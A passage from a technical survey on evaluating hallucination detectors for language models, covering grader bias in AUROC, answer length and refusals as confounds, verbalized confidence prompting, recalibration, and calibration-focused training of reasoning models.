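In several experiments so far, one detector's lead over another shrank or reversed when the researchers changed the grader. Every grader makes mistakes, and their effect on a comparison depends on whether they are related to the detectors' scores.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Santilli and colleagues work out how grading errors affect AUROC. Suppose first that the errors are random, so that among right answers, and also among wrong ones, the chance of a mistaken label does not depend on the detector's score. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. AUROC pairs one answer labelled right with one labelled wrong. With probability $ab$, both labels are correct, and the detector orders the pair correctly at its true rate. With probability $(1-a)(1-b)$,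 both labels are mistaken, so every correct ordering counts as an error. In the remaining pairs, only one label is mistaken. The two answers are then either both right or both wrong, and their order is a coin toss. Adding up the cases and simplifying gives

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

The factor $a + b - 1$ depends only on the grader, so it is the same for every detector. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.8$, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.71 and 0.64. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07, which makes a small gain harder to detect, but the order stays the same if the test set is large enough. Ielanskyi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a grader that flips each label with probability $p$. Their factor is $1 - 2p$, which holds when right and wrong answers are equally common.

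Systematic grading errors can change how detectors rank. Suppose that 100 answers are right and 100 are wrong, and that half of each group are long. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so a detector that treats long answers as doubtful and one that treats short answers as doubtful both have an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the grader labels all 50 long right answers as wrong. The answers labelled right are then all short, while 100 of the 150 labelled wrong are long. The AUROC of the first detector rises to 0.83, and that of the second falls to 0.17. If the grader had mislabelled 50 answers at random, both would have stayed at 0.5.

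Length is the obvious factor that affects both likelihood and grade, because sequence likelihood falls with every extra token and many word-overlap graders penalize extra words. Santilli and colleagues mention a less obvious factor, word rarity. An unusual word may lower both an answer's probability and its overlap with the reference. A word-overlap grader would therefore make likelihood look better than it is even if all the answers had the same length.

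### Seven graders on the same answers

Santilli and colleagues tested how much the choice of grader matters by running eight detectors on four models with about 7 billion parameters each (Falcon, Qwen 2.5 and two versions of Mistral). The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The models answered in "a single brief but complete sentence". The detectors included sequence likelihood, perplexity, mean token entropy, semantic entropy and trained probes, and the researchers also used answer length as a score. They then changed only the grader, using seven based on word overlap, text representations or a model's judgment. The two model graders were AlignScore and a prompted Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.

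The ranking of the detectors changed with the grader, and sequence likelihood, perplexity and the probes moved the most. Answer length did about as well as the real detectors under the graders based on word overlap or text representations, but came last under the model graders.

To decide which graders to rely on, the researchers collected human labels for 450 of Qwen's answers, with four annotators for each. The annotators judged only whether an answer meant the same as the reference and were told not to use their own knowledge. The two model graders agreed most closely with the human labels, followed by ROUGE-L recall, which is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer in the right order. ROUGE-L recall ignores extra words, so it has no direct bias against long answers, but a model can exploit it by listing several candidates. For example, "Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne"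 would get full marks if the reference were "Canberra".

The standard F1 version of ROUGE-L agreed with the annotators only at well-chosen cut-offs, and the best cut-off varied between datasets. At a poorly chosen cut-off, nearly all the answers received the same label. AlignScore was much less sensitive to the choice of cut-off.

These results support Santilli and colleagues' suspicion that length bias inflated the rank of sequence likelihood in the first LM-Polygraph paper. But length bias can't fully explain likelihood's success, because likelihood also ranked near the top in the later LM-Polygraph benchmark, which graded short answers with AlignScore.

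### ROUGE against a model grader

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *The Illusion of Progress* and reported figures for each model and dataset. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 on about 3,600 to 4,200 questions from each of NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. The prompt asked for an answer "as briefly as possible" and included either no examples or five. They graded every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini, which labelled it correct, incorrect or a refusal. They counted refusals as hallucinations.

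These AUROCs are averaged over the three datasets, with no examples in the prompt. EigenScore measures the spread of the model's internal representations of ten samples.

| | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, GPT-4o-mini | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
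| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Mean length of ten samples | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 |

Semantic entropy was the most consistent detector across the two models, and it beat perplexity on both models under both graders. Under ROUGE-L, answer length beat every detector in the table. The team also devised its own detector, eRank, based on how many dimensions the model's internal states occupy. For Llama, eRank scored 0.765 under ROUGE-L and 0.638 under GPT-4o-mini, which the team reports as an example of how ROUGE can mislead detector developers.

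Among the established detectors, the largest drop was for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a 31% drop from the original score. The paper's abstract reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score. Both percentages are measured from zero, but guessing already scores 0.5, so perplexity lost about three quarters of its lead over guessing.

Mistral often gave long answers despite the request for brevity, which probably explains why the drop was so large. When the reference is a single word and the answer contains it among $n$ words, the ROUGE-L grade is $2/(n+1)$, so only answers of up to five words pass the cut-off of 0.3. On NQ-Open, GPT-4o-mini accepted 39.0% of Mistral's answers and ROUGE-L only 7.8%, so ROUGE-L rejected at least four fifths of the answers that GPT-4o-mini accepted. A detector evaluated on such labels owes most of its score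 to separating short answers from long ones, and length alone had an AUROC of 0.934.

There is also some doubt about what the 0.852 measures. None of the 216 AUROCs in the paper's full results is below 0.5, although several are very close to it, which suggests that the program reversed any score that ranked answers the wrong way round. For Mistral, perplexity was negatively correlated with answer length (−0.42), while ROUGE-L labelled long answers as wrong. Low perplexity may therefore have gone with the label "wrong", whereas a detector normally treats high perplexity as the sign of a wrong answer. If so, perplexity used in the normal direction would have scored about 0.15 under ROUGE-L and 0.42 under GPT-4o-mini, both worse than guessing.

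Adding five examples of one- or two-word answers to the prompt changed the comparison. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, perplexity's score for Llama rose to 0.784, slightly ahead of semantic entropy at 0.773. For Mistral, semantic entropy stayed clearly ahead, at 0.732 to 0.635. The paper did not test raw sequence likelihood, which other researchers found to be better than the normalized version on short answers. Its results therefore show that semantic entropy is more robust than perplexity when answers vary in format, but they don't show how raw sequence likelihood would have done.

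Janiak and colleagues also asked people to check 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. Of the answers that ROUGE-L flagged as hallucinations, people agreed with 40%, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers chose the sample to highlight cases where the two graders disagreed, so these figures are not ordinary error rates. The sample must include some agreements, because both graders caught 95.7% of the real errors, which would be impossible if they disagreed on every answer. ROUGE-L had done far better in the hand check by Kuhn and colleagues, so its accuracy depends on how the model phrases its answers. The human check supports GPT-4o-mini as the better grader of Mistral's wordy answers.

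### Length as a detector

In a further experiment, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers and measured AUROC under ROUGE-L again. The content stayed the same, but the results improved:

| | Original | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

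The original values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match those of perplexity, but the SQuAD value does not, so it is unclear which detector the table describes. The rise occurs because repetition turns the label into a test of how short the original answer was, which benefits any detector related to length. For example, if the reference is one word, a three-word correct answer has a ROUGE-L grade of 0.5. Repeating it once makes it six words long and lowers the grade to 0.29, which is below the cut-off. A one-word correct answer still passes after four repetitions, with a grade of 0.33.

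This shows that ROUGE-L rewards detectors for tracking length, but length may also be a real sign of error. A model that lacks the answer may add background or explanation, and an early mistake can lead to more false statements. With five examples in the prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the grader, answer length had an AUROC of 0.671 for Llama and 0.693 for Mistral. For Mistral, that beats perplexity, and it takes no computation. The mean length of ten samples did better, at 0.721 and 0.713, but requires as much generation as semantic entropy, which beat every length score for both models.

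So length remained a reasonable detector in this study when a model graded the answers, but it came last in the study by Santilli and colleagues. Differences in models and questions cannot fully explain this, since both teams used Mistral 7B v0.3, TriviaQA and NQ-Open.

Refusals may explain why answer length detects wrong answers better than guessing. A refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than an answer such as "Paris", and it counts as wrong. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, which is about 27% of the answers counted as wrong. If every refusal were longer than every right answer, and length were otherwise unrelated to correctness, length would have an AUROC of 0.64. Its actual AUROC was 0.69, so refusals could account for most of its lead over guessing. The results across datasets fit this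 explanation. Adding examples made Llama refuse far more often on NQ-Open and SQuAD, and length became a better detector on both. Length became a worse detector on TriviaQA, where Llama refused only 95 questions.

But refusals can't explain the results for Mistral. With examples, it refused only 11 TriviaQA questions, about 1% of its wrong answers, and length still had an AUROC of 0.729. The two studies also treated refusals the same way. Santilli and colleagues used a grader that checks whether the answer means the same as the reference, so a refusal would normally count as wrong there too.

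The prompts probably matter more for Mistral. When a model has to answer in one full sentence, its answers are about equally long whether it knows the fact or is guessing, and much of the variation in length comes from the question. Length is a better indicator of guessing when the model may answer in one word. In line with this, the examples of very short answers raised the AUROC of length for Mistral on all three datasets. But neither team tried both prompts, so this explanation is untested.

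The two findings also conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared length with different methods. Santilli and colleagues included trained probes, raw likelihood and mean token entropy, none of which Janiak and colleagues tested. A score of 0.65 can therefore rank last in one set of methods and above several detectors in another.

Answer length doesn't always fail under model graders. When Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 scores using such graders, length was among the best three in 31% of the question-answering experiments, not far behind the greedy likelihood.

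Raw likelihood tends to penalize long answers, because an answer's negative log-likelihood equals its length times its average per token. It deserves credit for this if long answers really are wrong more often, but not if only the grader penalizes length. Reporting the AUROC of length alone, under the same grader, would help readers tell the two cases apart and would take little extra computation.

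### Choosing among graders

A researcher who tries several graders can report the results from the one that favours their own method. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this could help by picking the most favourable grader for each detector. The table gives the share of experiments in which each detector ranked in the top three.

| | Average of model graders | Most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
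| Greedy likelihood | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Least likely token | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Perplexity | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Length of the answer | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy, raw likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The single-answer scores gain the most, and greedy likelihood slightly overtakes semantic entropy when the graders are hand-picked. Few researchers would choose graders this deliberately, so the second column is an upper limit. But it shows that the choice of grader can bias the comparison towards simple baselines as easily as towards elaborate detectors.

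Some graders also have faults. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used programs for ROUGE-2 and BLEU, which count matching sequences of words, return zero if either text is shorter than those sequences. The minimum length is two words for ROUGE-2 and four for BLEU. Most reference answers in these datasets have one or two words, so BLEU gives a model no credit for answering "Canberra" when the reference is also "Canberra".

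A model grader's labels can also change with the prompt, the judge model, or a second run. With a single judge, this variation gave AUROC a standard deviation of up to 0.04, as large as many of the gains that papers report. The gap between two detectors may well vary less, because both are scored against the same labels and their AUROCs will partly move together. Even so, a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 on one dataset with one judge is weak evidence that one detector is better.

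Computing the AUROC separately with each judge's labels and averaging the results reduces random variation, but it can't remove a bias that all the judges share. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than ten added little benefit. The cost is low because a judge writes only a word or two per answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues paid about $40 for all their judgments.

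AlignScore is harder to assess. It agreed well with the human labels collected by Santilli and colleagues, but Ielanskyi and colleagues found that it ranked detectors differently from both word-overlap measures and prompted judges. They used the smaller version with default settings and say that adjustments might help. AlignScore's reliability matters because much of the LM-Polygraph benchmark depends on it.

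Some tasks don't need an approximate grader, because a program can run tests on generated code or check whether a text follows rules such as a required word count. Ielanskyi and colleagues included one benchmark of each kind, BigCodeBench and COLLIE. They found that simple scores were competitive in many settings, especially outside question answering, and that the greedy likelihood and EigenScore did well on the coding task's longer outputs. Length normalization hurt in nearly every setting, including on these two benchmarks. Grader bias can't explain the result there, so length must carry some real information about correctness, at least for these tasks.

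A valid rule-based text may have nothing in common with the reference except that both follow the rules. Model graders that were asked whether the two meant the same therefore ranked detectors badly. Only the largest graders agreed with the exact checks, and only after the researchers changed the prompt to ask whether the answer was correct.

### Refusals and confident errors

Even a grader that never makes a mistake needs a rule for how to count refusals. Counting them as wrong can make a detector look useful when it finds little else. Suppose a model gives 100 right answers, 60 refusals and 40 confident errors. A program that searches for the words "I don't know" and gives every other answer the same score has an AUROC of 0.80, because refusals make up 60% of the wrong answers and the confident errors tie with the right answers. Its AUROC is 0.50 on the confident errors alone, which are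 the errors a user can't see.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that only confident errors should count as hallucinations. They reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. All but one said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

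In their test, they ask the model each question it got wrong again, using up to 30 paraphrases and several instructions and sampling settings. If any version produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, because the model evidently had access to the fact. If no version does, they call the error a confabulation when the model never expresses doubt, and expressed uncertainty when it does so at least once. Expressed uncertainty covers both refusals and answers such as "I am not sure but maybe". "Confabulation" here means a persistent error, whereas Farquhar and colleagues used the word for answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

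The test was run on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using TriviaQA and SimpleQA. When every instruction asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were recoverable by rephrasing, 36% were persistent and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding one instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" changed these shares to 64%, 4% and 32%. Nearly all the persistent errors were on questions where the model would admit doubt if invited to.

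Seven detectors that use some form of uncertainty gave these average scores and missed these shares of each group:

| | Persistent errors | Recoverable errors | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, answers only | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Missed, answers only | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Score, "I don't know" allowed | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed, "I don't know" allowed | 50% | 36% | 31% |

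Kim and colleagues conclude that these detectors mostly pick up expressed uncertainty and are weakest on the persistent errors that remain once the model is allowed to say "I don't know". They also found that detectors based on internal states caught persistent errors better than recoverable ones, while detectors based on expressed uncertainty in the output were worst at catching persistent errors. The shares of errors missed varied widely between detectors, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points, so the averages are uncertain.

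The labels also weaken the conclusion because they describe the model's behavior across all versions of a question, while the detectors were given only the original. A question counts as expressed uncertainty if the model expresses doubt in any version, even if its answer to the original was confident and wrong. Only 2% of the errors fell into this group before the extra instruction, so most of the 32% must have been confident errors when the detectors scored them. Flagging such an answer is useful to the person reading it. High scores in this group may therefore show that the detectors can identify when a model lacks knowledge, even when its answer shows no doubt.

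The seven detectors include *SelfCheckGPT* but not sequence likelihood, semantic entropy or a plain request for a numerical confidence. The miss rates also don't show how often each detector flagged right answers, so we can't use them to rank the detectors. The recommendation to report refusals separately from confident errors still makes sense for any comparison. It would matter for the tests by Janiak and colleagues, where more than a quarter of the "hallucinations" in some of Llama's results were refusals that a keyword search could have found.

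## Asking the model how confident it is

Asking a model how likely its answer is to be right requires only the ability to send it questions. The quality of the model's stated confidence depends on the wording of the request, the scale, and how a program extracts the score from the reply, so designing this baseline takes as much care as designing any other detector.

### Five ways to ask

| Format | Example prompt | Cost beyond a plain answer |
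|---|---|---|
| Number with the answer | "What is the capital of Australia? Reply with your answer and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is right." | A few more tokens |
| Number afterwards | "You answered Canberra. From 0.0 to 1.0, how likely is that to be right?" | One short call |
| Several candidates | "Give your four best guesses at the capital of Australia, with a probability for each." | A reply several times as long |
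| P(True) | "Question: What is the capital of Australia? Proposed answer: Canberra. Is it (A) True or (B) False?" | One short call, plus token probabilities |
| Expected value over digits | "How sure are you that the capital of Australia is Canberra? Reply with one digit from 0 to 9." | One short call, plus token probabilities |

Asking the model to state a confidence number with its answer, or to give several candidate answers, changes the prompt and so may change the answer. The other three formats do not affect the answer.

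A tokenizer may have separate tokens for "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a leading space, so a program that reads the probability of only one of them may miss much of P(True). *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of these variants.

The expected value over digits applies the same idea to a rating scale. The program reads the probability $p(d)$ of each digit as the next token, rescales these to add up to 1, and averages:

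$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{d=0}^{9} d \, p(d)$$

Suppose the model gives the digit 9 a probability of 0.9 and 5 a probability of 0.1 for one answer, and 0.6 and 0.4 for another. It would most likely write "9" both times, but the expected values, divided by 9 to give a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.96 and 0.82. A single-digit scale is convenient because a number such as 85 may take two tokens. The main studies of stated confidence below all use the number the model wrote, so they don't show how much this averaging would help.

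### Early results, 2022 to 2023

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, completing a passage, and writing short Python programs. P(True) generally improved with model size, and for the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own samples helped more with short answers than with mathematics and code.

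Graded examples in the prompt mainly improved calibration and did little for AUROC. Leaving them out therefore hurts a detector less than the basic form's poor calibration suggests. Models of every size were also better at judging answers from smaller models than from larger ones, so a model's own answers are hard for it to judge.

In an appendix, the paper tests the length-normalized likelihood of the greedy answer. It uses this instead of raw likelihood because harder programming problems need longer answers, which would mix length into the score. Including length could have helped a detector, though, since longer answers would point to harder problems.

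Tian and colleagues studied chat assistants a year later. The table compares stated confidence with the share of sampled answers that agreed, which they used in place of token probabilities. It reports the calibration error and the area under the accuracy curve. SciQ is a set of science exam questions.

| | TriviaQA, error | TriviaQA, area | SciQ, error | SciQ, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, share of samples | 0.140 | 0.869 | 0.256 | 0.752 |
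| ChatGPT, one guess with a number | 0.068 | 0.879 | 0.234 | 0.744 |
| ChatGPT, four guesses with numbers | 0.054 | 0.896 | 0.065 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4, share of samples | 0.078 | 0.950 | 0.219 | 0.820 |
| GPT-4, one guess with a number | 0.024 | 0.937 | 0.201 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4, four guesses with numbers | 0.041 | 0.959 | 0.056 | 0.815 |

Stated confidence cut the calibration error by up to three quarters but changed the area under the curve by at most 0.03. Temperature scaling also removes much of the benefit of asking for four guesses instead of one. For ChatGPT on SciQ, it reduced the calibration error from 0.234 to 0.084 with one guess and from 0.065 to 0.051 with four.

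The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. Using a single stated number raised the area from 0.418 to 0.545 for ChatGPT and from 0.462 to 0.622 for GPT-4, and it helped four of the five models. A model can repeat a popular myth in every sample, so checking whether samples agree doesn't expose the mistake. ChatGPT and GPT-4 expressed less confidence on these questions than on ordinary trivia.

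Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, were more pessimistic. They asked five models to answer questions and state their confidence on eight datasets covering common sense, arithmetic, symbolic reasoning, law and ethics. Most stated values were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. The average AUROC ranged from 0.513 for GPT-3, barely above guessing, to 0.627 for GPT-4. The expected calibration error was 0.520 for GPT-3 and 0.180 for GPT-4.

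Agreement among five samples did better. These are AUROCs for GPT-3.5, with the four datasets other than GSM8K averaged:

| | GSM8K | Other four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after step-by-step reasoning | 0.548 | 0.564 |
| Stated confidence with several guesses | 0.585 | 0.669 |
| Agreement among five reasoned answers | 0.927 | 0.681 |

Outside GSM8K, then, a better prompt with a single reply gave most of the same gain over the reasoning prompt. But the prompts produced different answers, so the AUROCs in this table aren't based on the same mistakes. On GSM8K, for example, GPT-3.5 got 80% right when it reasoned first and 23% when it listed guesses.

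Xiong and colleagues also compared stated confidence with likelihood, using GPT-3 on five datasets. With the several-guess prompt, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.60 for sequence likelihood and 0.62 for the probability of only the tokens that give the final result. With the reasoning prompt, stated confidence fell to 0.50, while all three token-based scores were about 0.55. The gap is narrow in absolute terms, as the team says, but with the reasoning prompt stated confidence was essentially no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

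### Scoring the same answers

These comparisons changed the answers along with the scores. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) avoided this by keeping each answer, its stated confidence and its label fixed, and changing only how they measured the rest. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four MMLU subjects, mostly using open-ended questions. This gave 20 model-dataset combinations, with 734 to 1,155 questions each.

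Each model gave a short guess and a probability in one reply, using the one-stage prompt of Tian and colleagues. Kim and Kang then fed the same guess back to the model after different prompts and recorded its length-normalized likelihood each time. These are averages over the 20 combinations:

| Text before the answer | Mean likelihood | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
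| The question, with "Answer:" opening the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| A request for a short guess only | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original request for a guess and a probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both comparisons, which was 0.134 higher than likelihood's after the bare question and 0.055 lower after the original prompt. In the typical combination, changing the prompt moved the difference between the two scores by 0.189, compared with an average difference of 0.145 after the bare question. Changing the prompt also changed which score was better in 13 of the 20 combinations, and in 8 of these the 95% intervals for the difference excluded zero with both prompts.

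The instruction to be brief accounts for most of the effect. Without it, a chat model would probably begin with a phrase such as "The capital of Australia is", so it assigns a low probability to "Canberra" as the first word even when it reliably answers the question correctly. Asking for a probability hardly changed the ranking. In a multiple-choice format, where even the simplest prompt asks for a single letter, the score with the higher AUROC never changed.

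The effect on calibration was as large, at 0.287 in expected calibration error, but which prompt gave better calibrated likelihoods depended on how many questions the model got right. This is because the likelihoods were mostly below the models' accuracy after the bare question, but above it in all 20 combinations after the original prompt.

Kim and Kang found the same pattern with a 0–100 scale and in four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters. The pattern was weaker and less consistent in base models. They argue that no prompt is neutral and that the choice of prompt should depend on the use. A hallucination detector usually reads the token probabilities while the model writes its answer, as in the last row of the table. For that use, likelihood was the better score on average, though Kim and Kang did not test raw likelihood.

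Kim and Kang also put other answers in the place of the model's own guess and let it write only the probability:

| Supplied answer | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer, when right | 0.91 |
| The model's own answer, when wrong | 0.81 |
| The reference answer | 0.82 |
| Another model's wrong answer | 0.76 |
| The reference answer to a different question | 0.18 |

The models easily rejected an answer to a different question, but they gave a plausible mistake nearly as much confidence as the correct answer. On the same question, the reference answer got higher confidence than another model's mistake in 32% of pairs, equal confidence in 46% and lower confidence in 22%, which is a success rate of 0.55 if ties count as half. Confidence also depended on how a correct answer was written. On TriviaQA, the models gave the standard form 0.11 more confidence than the first alternative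 form on the dataset's list.

### Scale, ties and parsing

Ties are the main reason stated confidence ranks answers poorly even when it contains some information. Suppose a model states 95% confidence for 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and 80% confidence for the rest. If we pair right answers with wrong ones, 32% of the pairs are in the correct order, 12% are in the wrong order and 56% are tied. The AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is 0.32 + 0.28, or 0.60. A finer score that put 70% of the tied pairs in the correct order would raise it to 0.71. Ties also limit the choice of cut-off. If half the answers are right, a user can reject the 30% of answers with 80% confidence or reject none, but can't reject only the most doubtful tenth.

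In the extreme case, a model states the same confidence for every answer. With step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, GPT-4 got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Xiong and colleagues report a calibration error of only 0.064, but a constant score has an AUROC of 0.5.

A finer confidence scale helps only if the model uses the extra values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to state its confidence in several formats. On mathematics, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 with the labels low, medium and high, 0.79 with digits from 0 to 9, and 0.82 with probabilities. After an additional training stage, probabilities in steps of 0.05 gave 0.861 and steps of 0.01 gave 0.863, so using more than about twenty values added little.

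A program has to find the model's stated confidence in free text, and some replies contain no number. Likelihood doesn't have this problem because every generated answer has token probabilities. In Kim and Kang's main experiment, Ministral 3 8B on TruthfulQA had the highest share of unusable replies, at 10%, often because a long answer reached the 32-token limit before the probability. When they switched to the 0–100 scale and required the label "Probability:", only 26% of the replies from Llama 3 8B were usable, while each of the other models kept at least 99%.

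Researchers usually drop replies from which they can't parse a confidence score. This can bias the result, since the questions that produce these replies are unlikely to be a random sample, and a detector in use has to score every answer. In a fair test, researchers would either give unparsed replies a fixed fallback score or report the share they dropped. If they drop them, they should drop the same answers for every other detector.

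### Before or after the answer

A model can also state its confidence before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tried asking a model how confident it was, from 0% to 100%, that it could answer a question. Worked examples brought no major gains, so they instead trained the model to predict whether it would know the answer. The largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on TriviaQA. Like semantic entropy, this kind of score applies to the question rather than to a particular answer.

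The prompt affects whether it is better to ask for confidence with the answer or just after it. When asked for one guess, ChatGPT did better if it gave its confidence in the same reply. On SciQ, its area under the accuracy curve was 0.744, compared with 0.677 when a second message asked for its confidence. With two guesses, the areas were nearly equal, at 0.766 and 0.768 respectively.

Xiong and colleagues tried asking for confidence in a separate conversation, so that the model judges the answer without having just written it. This helped GPT-4 most consistently, but the several-guess prompt worked best for GPT-3.5. No prompt was best in every case, as in the LM-Polygraph benchmark. A researcher who tunes a sampling-based detector on held-out questions should therefore also use those questions to choose among a few confidence prompts.

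### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Temperature scaling can lower overconfident numbers, but a stated 100% has infinite log-odds and stays at 100%, so a program has to cap it below 100% first. Platt scaling rescales the log-odds and adds a constant, which can move all the scores up or down. Both methods keep the answers in the same order as long as the fitted slope is positive, as it was for Platt scaling in all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026).

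Isotonic regression can fit any non-decreasing curve, so it never reverses the order of two answers. It can merge neighbouring values into ties, which may change the AUROC slightly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), isotonic regression reduced the calibration error of stated confidence in four models from 0.16–0.27 to at most 0.032. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the paper's other confidence measure, and recalibration does not close that gap.

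Some adjustments change how answers rank by confidence. Tian and colleagues replaced each confidence phrase with its observed accuracy on other questions, so a phrase that sounds more certain can get a lower value than one that sounds less certain. For ChatGPT on SciQ, this cut the calibration error from 0.166 to 0.064 but lowered the area under the accuracy curve from 0.703 to 0.674. Fitting a separate curve for each subject can also change the relative order of answers from different subjects.

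A prompt can also improve calibration without making confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, its calibration error fell from 0.66 to 0.10 because its accuracy rose from 28% to 80%, closer to its already high confidence. But its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55.

Calibration still matters to someone who has to decide what to do with an answer. For this reason, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) criticize metrics that depend only on the order of confidence scores in *ECUASn*. If accepting a wrong answer costs five times as much as having a person check an answer, the user should send an answer for checking whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 20%. A model that states 95% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time would lead the user to accept all of them.

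A calibration curve also has to be fitted with the same prompt it will be used with. Kim and Kang fitted isotonic curves to likelihoods measured after one prompt, then applied them to likelihoods of the same answers measured after another. The Brier score rose to about 0.32 whichever prompt the curve was fitted on, which is worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

### Training reasoning models to use the whole scale

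Developers can also train a model to give more accurate confidence scores. Wang and colleagues studied this in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses included a confidence score below 0.5, and the scores clustered on a few high values even when the answer was wrong.

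Reinforcement learning is a common remedy. One method, RLCR, rewards each response with

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A confident right answer earns about 1 and a confident wrong answer about −1, while a wrong answer stated with a confidence of 0.1 loses only 0.01.

The difficulty is that the model learns only from the values it tries. If it states value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the strength of the push towards that value is

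$$\pi_i \,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$, counting only the squared-error part, and $J$ is the average over all the values it might state. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, and states 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.30 in the other 1%. Although 0.30 is the best value, the push towards it is only 0.004. If the model stated both values equally often, the push would be 0.106, about 25 times as strong.

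When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the calibration error fell during training but the AUROC did not rise. The trained model's confidence also adjusted poorly to difficulty. Its accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier mathematics benchmark to a harder one, while its mean confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the share of right answers and its own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the share is 0.4, so right responses get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. The researchers then select equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that the model trains on the full range of confidence levels. It learns the reasoning only from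 right responses but the confidence from all of them.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics benchmarks and on eight others, which are mostly factual questions:

| Training | Mathematics, AUROC | Mathematics, calibration error | Other, AUROC | Other, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
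| RLCR only | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Mean of five reinforcement methods | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| The same five after CalibSFT | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

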